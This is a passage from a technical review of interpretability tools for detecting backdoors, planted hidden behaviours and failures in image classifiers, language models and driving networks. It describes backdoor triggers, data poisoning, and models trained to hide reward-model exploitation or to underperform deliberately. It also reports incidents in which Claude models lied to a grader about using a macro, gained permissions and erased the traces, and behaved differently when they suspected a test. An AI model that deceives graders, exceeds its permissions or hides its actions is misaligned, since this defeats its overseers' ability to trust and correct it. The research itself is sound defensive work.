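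The following year, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reported on a contest to beat the 49% record and to identify four further secret triggers, all ordinary objects: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One team set a new record. Of the five entries, two named all four secret triggers, two named three, and one named only one. Entrants still could not identify style triggers.

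Both winning entries for the secret triggers compared the backdoored network with a clean one. *TextCAVs* (2024) describes the simpler method, which uses CLIP, a model that links images with text, to translate a word into a direction in the target network's activations. It then measures how much a small step in that direction would change the score for a class. A language model supplies a long list of candidate words, and the program ranks them by how much more sensitive the backdoored network is to each word than the clean network. If "spoon" strongly affects the lawn-mower class in the backdoored network but not the clean one, it is probably the trigger.

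The contestants, however, knew in advance how many secret backdoors there were, that the triggers were natural objects, and which class each one produced. They also had a clean network trained on the same 1,000 classes. Somebody who downloads a model from an unknown source usually has none of this.

### Confirming a fault and discovering one

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what the user knew beforehand. An engineer confirming a suspected fault only has to test whether the model relies on a particular feature, while one looking for an unknown fault must also find the feature. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone confirming a shortcut with heatmaps to choose images that contain the suspected signal and explain the output for the class linked to that signal. Following this advice requires already having a signal and a class in mind, which is most of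 what someone looking for an unknown shortcut needs to find out.

That person can also test the feature directly, as with the ruler in the lesion photographs. Adebayo and colleagues and Lapuschkin and colleagues both used such tests to show that a model used the shortcut. Direct tests avoid the false alarms that heatmaps can produce.

Heatmaps are more useful for discovery, but only if the feature is present in the images, the method marks it clearly and the viewer realises that it shouldn't matter. The horse tag was an easy case because it appeared in a fifth of the pictures, always near the bottom, and obviously wasn't part of a horse. People overlooked the blue padding until a program had grouped the heatmaps. Attribution methods barely marked the blurred background. A well-hidden trigger isn't in the available images, so feature synthesis is the better tool for finding backdoors, even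 though people often can't recognise the pictures it produces.

Published discoveries also make heatmaps look more effective than they are, because researchers report the shortcuts they find but can't report the ones they miss. The planted-fault studies correct for this, so I would give their modest numbers more weight than the horse example.

### Shortcuts in pretrained models

Developers now usually build an image classifier by training a small classifier on top of a large pretrained model, which turns each image into a list of numbers called a representation. A shortcut in the pretrained model can then spread to every system built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts in models trained without task-specific labels. They used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that shows which pairs of regions in two images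 make their representations similar.

A medical example is PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. A COVID-19 classifier built on it reached 88.6% accuracy on chest X-rays, averaged over the two classes. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both had writing on them. The classifier made no errors on test images from the US National Institutes of Health. In the other test images, a more varied collection from GitHub, it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 images labelled negative for the disease (40%). With so few images, the exact rate is uncertain.

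Developers can expose this problem without explanations by computing accuracy separately for each source. But as Kauffmann and colleagues point out, they must know where each image came from and think to divide the images that way. BiLRP required neither the sources nor a particular diagnostic task. This is a better case for explanations than the horse tag, because the alternative method is good and it is clear what it can miss.

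The same analysis found that the original CLIP relied on logos to match pictures of garbage trucks. When the researchers put a logo on every test image, a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5% accuracy, while a conventionally trained network fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the weakness more to the training method than to the data. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and text inside an image often helps it do so.

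A factory-inspection model detected defects by measuring how much a picture differed from pictures of sound products. LRP showed that fine-grained noise contributed to its scores. When the researchers switched to a method of shrinking the pictures that improved image quality but smoothed away this noise, the share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%.

Engineers can retrain a model to drop a shortcut, but Kauffmann and colleagues used simpler repairs. They removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, which brought accuracy on the images with logos back to 85.0%. For the inspection model, they blurred the input slightly, which restored nearly all of its performance. The study shows that experts using their own tools can find faults that nobody had planted and verify them by intervening. It doesn't measure how many faults they missed, or whether other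 people would do as well.

### Catching a trigger in use

Some recent methods for detecting backdoors don't show the explanation to a person at all. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, built a monitor that checks whether a small set of trusted images can account for the model's answer to a new one. It makes many small random changes to the network's parameters and records how the loss, a measure of error, varies on the new image and on each trusted image. Since nobody knows the right label for the new image, the monitor uses the model's own answer. The basic score is

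score(x) = average over trusted images z of corr(loss on z, loss on x)

where "corr" is the correlation across all the parameter changes. Suppose the network recognises a new picture as an aeroplane by its wings. A change that disrupts the detection of wings will then increase the loss on both this picture and the trusted aeroplanes, so the correlation is high. If the network says "aeroplane" only because of a checkerboard pattern in the corner, the two losses vary more independently and the monitor flags the image. For image classifiers, the researchers average the correlations within each class and take the highest average, because a normal picture should resemble at least one class.

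Keenan and colleagues also explain why a hidden backdoor should be detectable in this way. A backdoor that depended on the same parameters as normal predictions would reduce the model's accuracy, and somebody would probably notice. To stay hidden, it therefore has to rely mainly on parameters that matter little for clean images. In tests with seven attacks on four datasets, the monitor had an average defence rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It needs full access to the model and a set of images known to be clean, but it doesn't require guessing anything about the trigger.

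*BackdoorIDS* (2026) uses a simpler signal to protect pretrained vision models. It masks more and more of an image and tracks the model's representation of it. If the image contains a backdoor trigger, the trigger dominates the representation, so the representation barely changes at first. Once the mask covers about half of the trigger, the trigger stops working and the representation changes sharply. The method draws on an explanation of how backdoors affect a model's attention, but the test only requires the model's output for each masked image.

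A defender who detects a backdoor still doesn't know how it got into the model. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) addresses this by tracing a model's answer back to the training images responsible for it. The researchers tested their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They added a tiny black-and-white grid to 1% of the training images, 50 per class, and gave those images false labels. Given a new image with the grid, the method retrieved the poisoned training images almost perfectly, while methods based on influence functions did poorly.

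Keenan and colleagues' monitor also uses influence functions, but its task is easier than tracing. It only has to detect that a new image has little in common with the clean ones, while tracing requires picking out the right 50 images from the whole training set. A defender could first use the monitor to flag a suspicious image, then use tracing to find the poisoned data behind it. The second step requires the training data, which most people who download a pretrained model don't have.

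## Auditing language models for hidden behaviour

A language model can write almost anything, and an unwanted behaviour may appear only with certain users or on certain subjects. Researchers use auditing games to test which tools reveal such behaviour. One group trains a behaviour into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to identify it. Because the first group knows the answer, it can measure how much each tool helps, much as Casper and colleagues did with planted backdoors.

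Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organised a game of this kind in 2025. The target model had learned to exploit its reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious study that listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to act on most of these biases and conceal why. Three of the four human teams discovered the hidden objective. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) noted in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that success depended on access to the training data. An investigator who can search that data can come across the invented documents. In a real audit, the relevant data may be very rare, or the behaviour may not come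 from any particular document.

Human teams are also scarce, and they can't play the same game again once they know the answer.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent investigate 56 models. They made each model by planting one of 14 behaviours in a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees while treating everyone else normally.

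Each behaviour comes in four versions, because the training method might affect how easy the behaviour is to find. The researchers trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of these models readily described their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. For half of the models, they used only examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. For the other half, they used a method called KTO, which also learns from examples to avoid, and included answers that did reveal it. The models trained with KTO were less likely to disclose their behaviour.

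The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each run it questioned a target until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then submitted ten guesses. Another language model judged whether any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every target and set of tools.

The study compared 13 configurations. In one, the agent could only chat with the target. In each of the others, it also had one tool. Some of the black-box tools change the format of the conversation. Prefilling forces the target to begin its answer with words the agent chose. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion removes the chat format and has the target continue raw text. Each of these also had a scaffolded version, in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts and the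 agent received all the results.

The white-box tools work on the target's activations:

- **Sparse autoencoders (SAEs)** are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. For example, activation ≈ 2.1 × "regulation" + 0.8 × "criticism of government", with every other entry at zero. Researchers or language models label each feature by looking at the texts that trigger it most strongly.
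- **Activation oracles** are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain English.
- **The logit lens** shows which words the model would predict if its computation stopped at a middle layer.
- **Steering vectors** change activations as well as reading them. Researchers subtract the activations for dishonest answers from those for honest ones, for instance, and add the difference back while the model writes, which should push it toward honesty. AuditBench included two kinds, one for honesty and one based on prompts that had elicited confessions.

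### What the tools added

The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool was scaffolded text completion (58.0%), followed by scaffolded user sampling (53.2%) and scaffolded prefilling (51.6%). Without scaffolding, these three tools did no better than chat.

The white-box tools helped most on the easiest targets, the document-trained models that had not gone through KTO. On these, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat to 46.9% with a white-box tool, but scaffolded text completion reached 86.6%. On KTO-trained models, the white-box tools lowered the agent's average success rate by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for transcript-trained ones. Honesty steering did badly almost everywhere, with an overall success rate of 22.3%.

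Much of scaffolded text completion's lead comes from how the researchers planted the behaviours. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar text when it continues raw text. The tool's success rates on the two groups of document-trained models were 86.6% and 82.6%. Since all four groups are the same size, its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the transcript-trained models, close to chat's rate. On the hardest group, the transcript-trained models with KTO, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%. A developer who doesn't know how a behaviour got into a model therefore can't assume that scaffolded text completion will work.

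SAEs helped in some cases. One document-trained model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat and 8 of 16 with SAEs. The SAE features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling did help, because the target wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

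### Why good evidence didn't always help

Some tools produced informative output in separate tests but did not improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three reasons for it.

Agents often neglected the tool or used it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents with prefilling often made the target begin with words it would probably have produced anyway, which revealed nothing.

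Noisy output also drew agents away from better lines of inquiry. Models under honesty steering often confessed to misconduct they didn't engage in, and the agent then pursued the false confession. Petri, a black-box automated testing program, supplied summaries of 50 suspicious conversations with the target, and agents that read them questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them. On the easiest targets, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

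Even when agents looked at the right evidence, they sometimes failed to work out what it meant. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested for the cheat.

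The last problem resembles one with heatmaps for image classifiers, where people saw the blue padding but did not consider it important. This problem may shrink as agents improve, since Haiku 4.5 is a weak investigator by the standards of late 2026. Scaffolding already reduces the first problem by running the tool for the agent. But Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of the SAEs and activation oracles in several stages before an agent could use it, so these tools also had help.

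### Better tools

White-box tools have improved since AuditBench appeared. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, replaced its honesty steering with a more selective kind. The original tool adds the same vector at every token. Theirs first measures how far each token's activation lies along the honesty direction and changes only those below a boundary. If ρ is the token's position and m is the boundary, one version moves the token to

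ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

where α sets the strength. With α = 1 and the boundary at 0, a token at −3 moves to 3, a token at −0.1 moves to 0.1, and a token at 2 stays where it is. On AuditBench's document-trained models, this raised the success rate to between 80% and 90%, from about 40% with the original tool by their count. That is roughly level with scaffolded text completion, which needs no access to the model's internals. It is also debatable whether steering is an explanation method, since the investigator learns about the behaviour from what the steered model writes and may never look at an activation.

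In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of Llama to have known behaviours. They then trained one small add-on, an adapter, that makes every copy describe its own behaviour when asked, and attached it to models with unknown behaviours. On AuditBench, an agent with this adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. In AuditBench's own results, scaffolded text completion succeeded 58.0% of the time, which would reduce the lead to one percentage point. The adapter also produces many false alarms, because it tends to report behaviours from its own training that the audited model doesn't have.

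The adapter looks more useful against tampering that the training data conceals. Shenoy and colleagues tested nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The training data for such an attack consists of harmless text and encrypted text, so inspecting it may not reveal the attack. A program summarised the adapter's reports into five guesses per model, and the five included a correct guess 57.8% of the time. On two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform deliberately, the adapter reported some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models without that behaviour. Ten earlier detection methods had failed on those two models, but a gap of this size would hardly be enough to show whether a single suspect model was underperforming deliberately.

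Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, turn activations into text without any labelled examples. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation h and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover h. Training rewards the pair for reducing the error

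‖h − reconstruction‖²

and the researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained. This is 1 minus the NLA's error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. To keep descriptions readable, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of text. NLAs still often invent details, such as a quotation that never appeared in the conversation. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than specifics, or when they recur over several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*,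 found that unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour, and proposed a different training signal that limits the increase.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replayed the 2025 game on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, with an AI agent as the auditor. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other white-box tools. This is some of the best evidence that reading activations can help in an audit. SAEs trained on general text didn't help, although they showed features for individual quirks such as chocolate in recipes.

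The result depended on the choice of layer. The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had already located the concept of reward-model bias, and the output of NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention it. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. And when the agent could search the documents used in the first stage of training, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

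### Behaviours that nobody planted

All of these games use deliberately planted behaviours. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviours that arose on their own. Its system, CHIVE, runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model flags anything unexpected in the responses. An agent then edits the prompt, collects new responses to each version and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes. Finally, a separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

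One investigation concerned Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, which had to explain a script containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. With max = 10 and min = 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent changed only the parameter names, to a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

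This is a counterfactual explanation, and the experiment that produced it also confirms it. The experiment required no access to activations and cost about two dollars in fees for the investigating model, so for faults like this, such experiments are a cheap and strong alternative to white-box tools.

Karvonen and colleagues used these results to test whether white-box tools help predict what an edit will do. They wrote claims of the form "this edit will change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, and as false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. A predictor model read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the text alone or with up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

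The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Text only | Activation oracle | NLA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

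None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools still didn't help when the researchers tried more tool calls, more tokens per call or another target model, or when they had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit would change, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues examined the NLA descriptions for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement that one caused the other in three cases (0.6%). Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated what the predictor could see in the text. The NLA also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so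 the changes roughly cancelled out.

In one case, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch tend to set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", though the user hadn't named one. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions at that point mentioned famous streamers, which was plausible because xQc is one. With these descriptions, the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without them, it had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

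### Objections to the two tests

Karvonen and colleagues think that auditing games may make white-box tools look better than they are. A planted behaviour often leaves traces in the activations that don't come from the conversation. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for a concept that nobody has mentioned. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, where anyone can read it. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults developed more diffusely. This objection matters less for security than for safety, because an attacker who tampers with a model by training it further makes the sort of narrow change that the games imitate.

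One criticism of CHIVE is that it tests the wrong skill. Its predictor only has to judge a hypothesis it is given, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for generating hypotheses. To address this, Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without revealing the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, each model included the right cause in its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This result considerably weakens the case for the tools, although the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have unintentionally included helpful details.

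CHIVE also excludes tools that intervene, such as steering. The correct answer to each claim comes from an intervention, so a predictor that could change the prompt or the activations could more or less run the experiment. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the negative result covers only tools that read activations. The test also covers only questions that someone could settle by editing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limitation and point out that white-box tools are most valuable where no such edit exists, such as when determining whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced a model's answer.

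Better tools might eventually pass the test, but early results are discouraging. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to improve an NLA by giving it activations from many layers and from earlier tokens, and by rewarding it for accurate claims. The new version did better on most of their tests. One exception was a test in which a mark next to a wrong option in a multiple-choice question sometimes misled the model. The NLA's description had to show whether the model would have answered differently without the mark, and neither the changes nor longer training helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, describing the network's state at one moment more accurately wouldn't be enough, and a tool would have to examine how the network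 computes its answer.

In another of their tests, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was better at naming the historical period of a book or the native language of a writer when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. So its activations contained information that it could not report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either input, and it read only the text. An investigator auditing a small model can often have a stronger model read the text instead of using the white-box tool, but a developer auditing the strongest available model has no stronger model to use.

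### Audits of real models

Anthropic has tested NLAs outside laboratory games by using them to audit models before release. In several published cases, other methods had already revealed the behaviour and the NLA helped explain it. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA described the user as a Russian speaker well before the first Russian word, and in one conversation even before the user mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the responses in the original language, a fault the developers could repair. However, this is one of the four causes that the older Claude models could guess from a description.

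In another case, automated tests found Opus 4.6 ignoring the output of a calculation tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA suggested that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question. A separate white-box method, which traces how features influence the output, supported this account. This mattered for safety because the model might instead have planned to deceive the user, but the NLA showed references to deception only when it reported 491.

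Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, was told not to write a macro (a stored sequence of commands) and wrote one anyway. It also added a line to its program saying that it had used no macro. The NLA's descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead whoever was grading the task. Anyone who read the program could have found the broken rule, so the NLA's contribution was evidence about the motive. The same holds for an incident that Bazzani and Mossing mention, in which an early version of Mythos Preview gained permissions it shouldn't have had and removed the traces. NLA descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Anthropic similarly reported that when Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions, its internal state indicated that it was aware they were transgressive.

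Unspoken awareness of being tested is the closest thing to a problem that behavioural tests had missed. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use, which would make the test misleading. Developers mostly check for this awareness by looking for mentions of a test in what the model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response by Opus 4.6 and checked whether any of the NLA's descriptions at those tokens referred to a test. They found such references in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model had never mentioned a test. The rate was 16% on an evaluation for destructive actions during programming, and below 1% in ordinary conversations from Anthropic's chat service.

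Nobody can check these figures directly, because no independent record exists of what the model represented. The researchers instead tested whether the measurement changed as expected under different conditions. It rose when they steered the model toward awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic also tended to lower it. These results support using the NLA to compare evaluations, but not to estimate how often the model suspects a test. On an evaluation that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA showed fewer signs of awareness than the model's own text did, because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

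Bazzani and Mossing describe a similar discovery from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, where NLAs showed apparent reasoning about a grader although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned one. Findings like these can help developers make tests more realistic or treat good results with more caution. But they aren't examples of a white-box tool exposing a harmful action that ordinary testing had missed. There may also be easier ways to obtain them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might detect the same awareness, or that a developer could ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. They prefer the NLA to a follow-up question partly because a deceptive model could lie. That is a good reason in principle, but a measured comparison would be needed to show how much the NLA adds.

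## Predicting driving failures from attention maps

An audit happens before a model is used, but a self-driving car may later meet weather or roads that nobody tested. It needs a runtime monitor that warns early enough for a driver or a backup program to take over. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) built such a monitor from heatmaps. The monitor checks DAVE-2, a small neural network from NVIDIA that takes the image from a front camera and outputs a steering angle between 25 degrees left and 25 degrees right. The network learned to keep a car on the road by imitating a human driver in a simulator.

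### From heatmap to alarm

ThirdEye relies on the idea that the network's heatmaps change shortly before a failure. In normal driving, they are brightest along the edges of the road. In the paper's example, much of the brightness moves to the background a few seconds before the car leaves the road. The paper calls these heatmaps attention maps, but they are SmoothGrad attribution maps for the steering angle.

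The monitor works in five steps:

1. For each camera frame, it computes a SmoothGrad map from 20 noisy copies.
2. It reduces the map to a single score. Stocco and colleagues tried the map's average brightness, the change from the previous map, and a reconstruction error. The last of these uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers (here two) and then tries to rebuild it. Because the autoencoder has seen only maps from normal driving, it rebuilds unusual ones badly.
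3. It groups the scores into windows of about a second and keeps the highest in each. Keeping the mean worked much less well.
4. Before the monitor goes into use, a program fits a probability distribution to the scores from normal driving and sets a threshold that 95% of them should stay below.
5. On the road, any window that exceeds the threshold raises an alarm.

Suppose the threshold for the change score is 0.05. If three successive maps have average brightnesses of 0.20, 0.21 and 0.33, the changes are 0.01 and 0.12, and the second change triggers the alarm.

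The method needs no examples of failures, which is useful because developers can't collect every kind in advance. But it regularly raises false alarms. If 5% of normal one-second windows exceed the threshold, the method produces about three false alarms a minute in good weather.

### The comparison with SelfOracle

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye on 349 failures in which the car left the road. They recorded 51 laps in conditions missing from the network's sunny training data: 21 in severe weather or darkness, and 30 in milder rain, fog or snow. They recorded another 20 laps in good weather with faulty networks, which were made by using a program to damage their training, for example by mislabelling some of the data. The damaged networks caused two thirds of the failures.

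The baseline was SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that uses no explanations or other information from the driving network. It passes the camera picture itself through an autoencoder and raises an alarm when the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original.

With the change score, ThirdEye predicted 98% of failures (its recall) three seconds ahead, averaged over the three sets of laps. At 30 miles per hour, the car travelled about 40 metres in that time. ThirdEye's alarms were correct 44% of the time (its precision). SelfOracle had a recall of 75% and a precision of 27%.

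The damaged networks account for much of the difference. Three seconds ahead, ThirdEye predicted all of their failures and SelfOracle predicted 54%. In one case, a damaged network drove straight off the road at a right-hand bend. The view was sunny and familiar until the car had left the road, so SelfOracle reacted too late, while ThirdEye's score rose a few seconds earlier. In mild weather the two monitors had almost the same recall.

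The paper also reports a combined score, F3, which gives recall much more weight than precision:

F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

By this measure ThirdEye scored 85% overall and SelfOracle 57%, a relative advantage of 49%. One of the figures averaged into SelfOracle's score looks wrong. The paper gives SelfOracle an F3 of 33% in severe weather, but the precision and recall printed beside it (23% and 87%) would give 68%. Averaging over different kinds of weather could explain part of the gap, but the same F3 values appear for a second version of SelfOracle with different precision and recall, which suggests a copying error. If 68% is right, SelfOracle's overall score rises to about 69% and ThirdEye's relative advantage falls to roughly 24%.

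The choice of baseline is a larger problem. Unlike SelfOracle, ThirdEye has access to the driving network, so the experiment can't show whether heatmaps in particular were useful or whether any information from inside the network would have worked as well. Stocco and colleagues mentioned other white-box methods, including measures of uncertainty, but considered them generally too slow to use on the road and harder to add to an existing network.

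### When several networks disagree

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) made the missing comparison in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. Two of the three had worked on ThirdEye. The study used the same simulator and sets of laps, and it corrected a flaw in the earlier test. Different computers had recorded the laps at different frame rates, so a fixed window of 15 frames had covered different lengths of time.

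Their best method was a deep ensemble. An engineer trains several copies of the same network on the same data, starting each from different random numbers. In use, every copy proposes a steering angle. The average is the ensemble's answer, and the variance measures its uncertainty:

variance = average of (each network's angle − the average angle)²

On a familiar road, five networks might predict steering angles of 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 degrees. The average is 4.0 and the variance is 0.02. In heavy snow, they might predict −6, −1, 3, 4 and 10 degrees. The average, 2, looks like an ordinary steering angle, but the variance is 28.4. The monitor raises an alarm when the variance exceeds a threshold set from normal driving, as ThirdEye does with its own score.

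The other method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network many times on the same picture, each time with randomly chosen neurons switched off, and measures how much the answers vary.

The table gives precision and recall, in that order, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Monitor | Severe weather | Mild weather | Damaged networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 91% / 90% | 98% / 93% | 96% / 94% |
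| Ensemble of 5 | 42% / 100% | 91% / 89% | 100% / 92% | 78% / 94% |
| Monte Carlo dropout (32 runs) | 22% / 96% | 26% / 83% | 63% / 95% | 37% / 92% |
| SelfOracle | 72% / 95% | 44% / 84% | 65% / 57% | 60% / 79% |
| ThirdEye | 19% / 94% | 12% / 75% | 43% / 95% | 24% / 88% |

The ensemble of 50 predicted nearly all failures up to two seconds ahead with no false alarms. Three seconds ahead, its precision was 89%. An ensemble of five is more practical and had the same average recall, but it gave many false alarms in severe weather. ThirdEye had beaten SelfOracle in the first study but did worse overall in this one. It was still far better than SelfOracle at catching the failures of damaged networks.

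The heatmaps turned out to be slower than the ensembles. An ensemble of five needed 2.5 milliseconds per picture, and Grewal and colleagues found ThirdEye 105 times slower than the ensembles because it has to compute a heatmap for every frame.

The comparison shows each monitor at the threshold that gave it the best F3 score in these tests, which overstates how well they all perform. It also covers only one small network on one simulator. The ensembles consisted of newly trained, healthy networks, and they appear to have processed images recorded while other networks drove. If so, they didn't measure a damaged network's own uncertainty. They may have detected that it had steered the car into an unusual position, which is still a useful warning.

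The ensemble probably succeeds partly because it measures disagreement about the steering angle itself. Its networks all fit the training data, so they agree where the data determine the right angle and tend to differ where the data don't. A heatmap shows how sensitive one network's steering angle is to each pixel. It can change because the road bends or a shadow falls across it, even when the steering is correct, and it can stay much the same when the steering is wrong. Grewal and colleagues call ThirdEye's scores only a proxy for uncertainty.

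Ensembles can also miss failures, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, as when the three lesion classifiers all learned to rely on rulers. Not every measure of uncertainty is better than the alternatives. Monte Carlo dropout had an overall F3 of 76%, against 75% for SelfOracle, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### A heatmap that nobody reads

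People normally look at heatmaps to learn what a model relies on. ThirdEye used them "quantitatively", as Stocco and colleagues put it. Nobody looked at a map during the test, and the alarm didn't depend on what was in it. Rearranging the pixels of every map in the same random way would make the road unrecognisable to a person, but it wouldn't alter the average brightness or the amount of change from one map to the next, which was the score behind the 98%. Only the autoencoder could be affected.

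ThirdEye therefore treats the explanation as a statistical signal, which can be useful without being understandable or even faithful, as long as it changes reliably before a failure. The heatmap should be compared with other signals, such as the variance of an ensemble, and on this evidence it performs worse. Probes that detect misuse in a language model's activations also work as signals, so they should be compared with other signals too.

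*XMutant* (2025), a tool for testing neural networks, uses ThirdEye's change score to guide its search for conditions that make a simulated car fail. Here too, a program uses the score directly.

### Tests on recorded real driving

Later studies moved from networks that output a single steering angle to planners, which use pictures from several cameras to plan the car's path for the next few seconds. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three planners on nuScenes, a set of real-road recordings. Their attribution method hides parts of the pictures from six cameras and measures how far the planned path moves. They computed three statistics of how concentrated the attribution is across all the pictures, within each picture and between cameras. They expected a planner that depends on one small region or one camera to be less safe.

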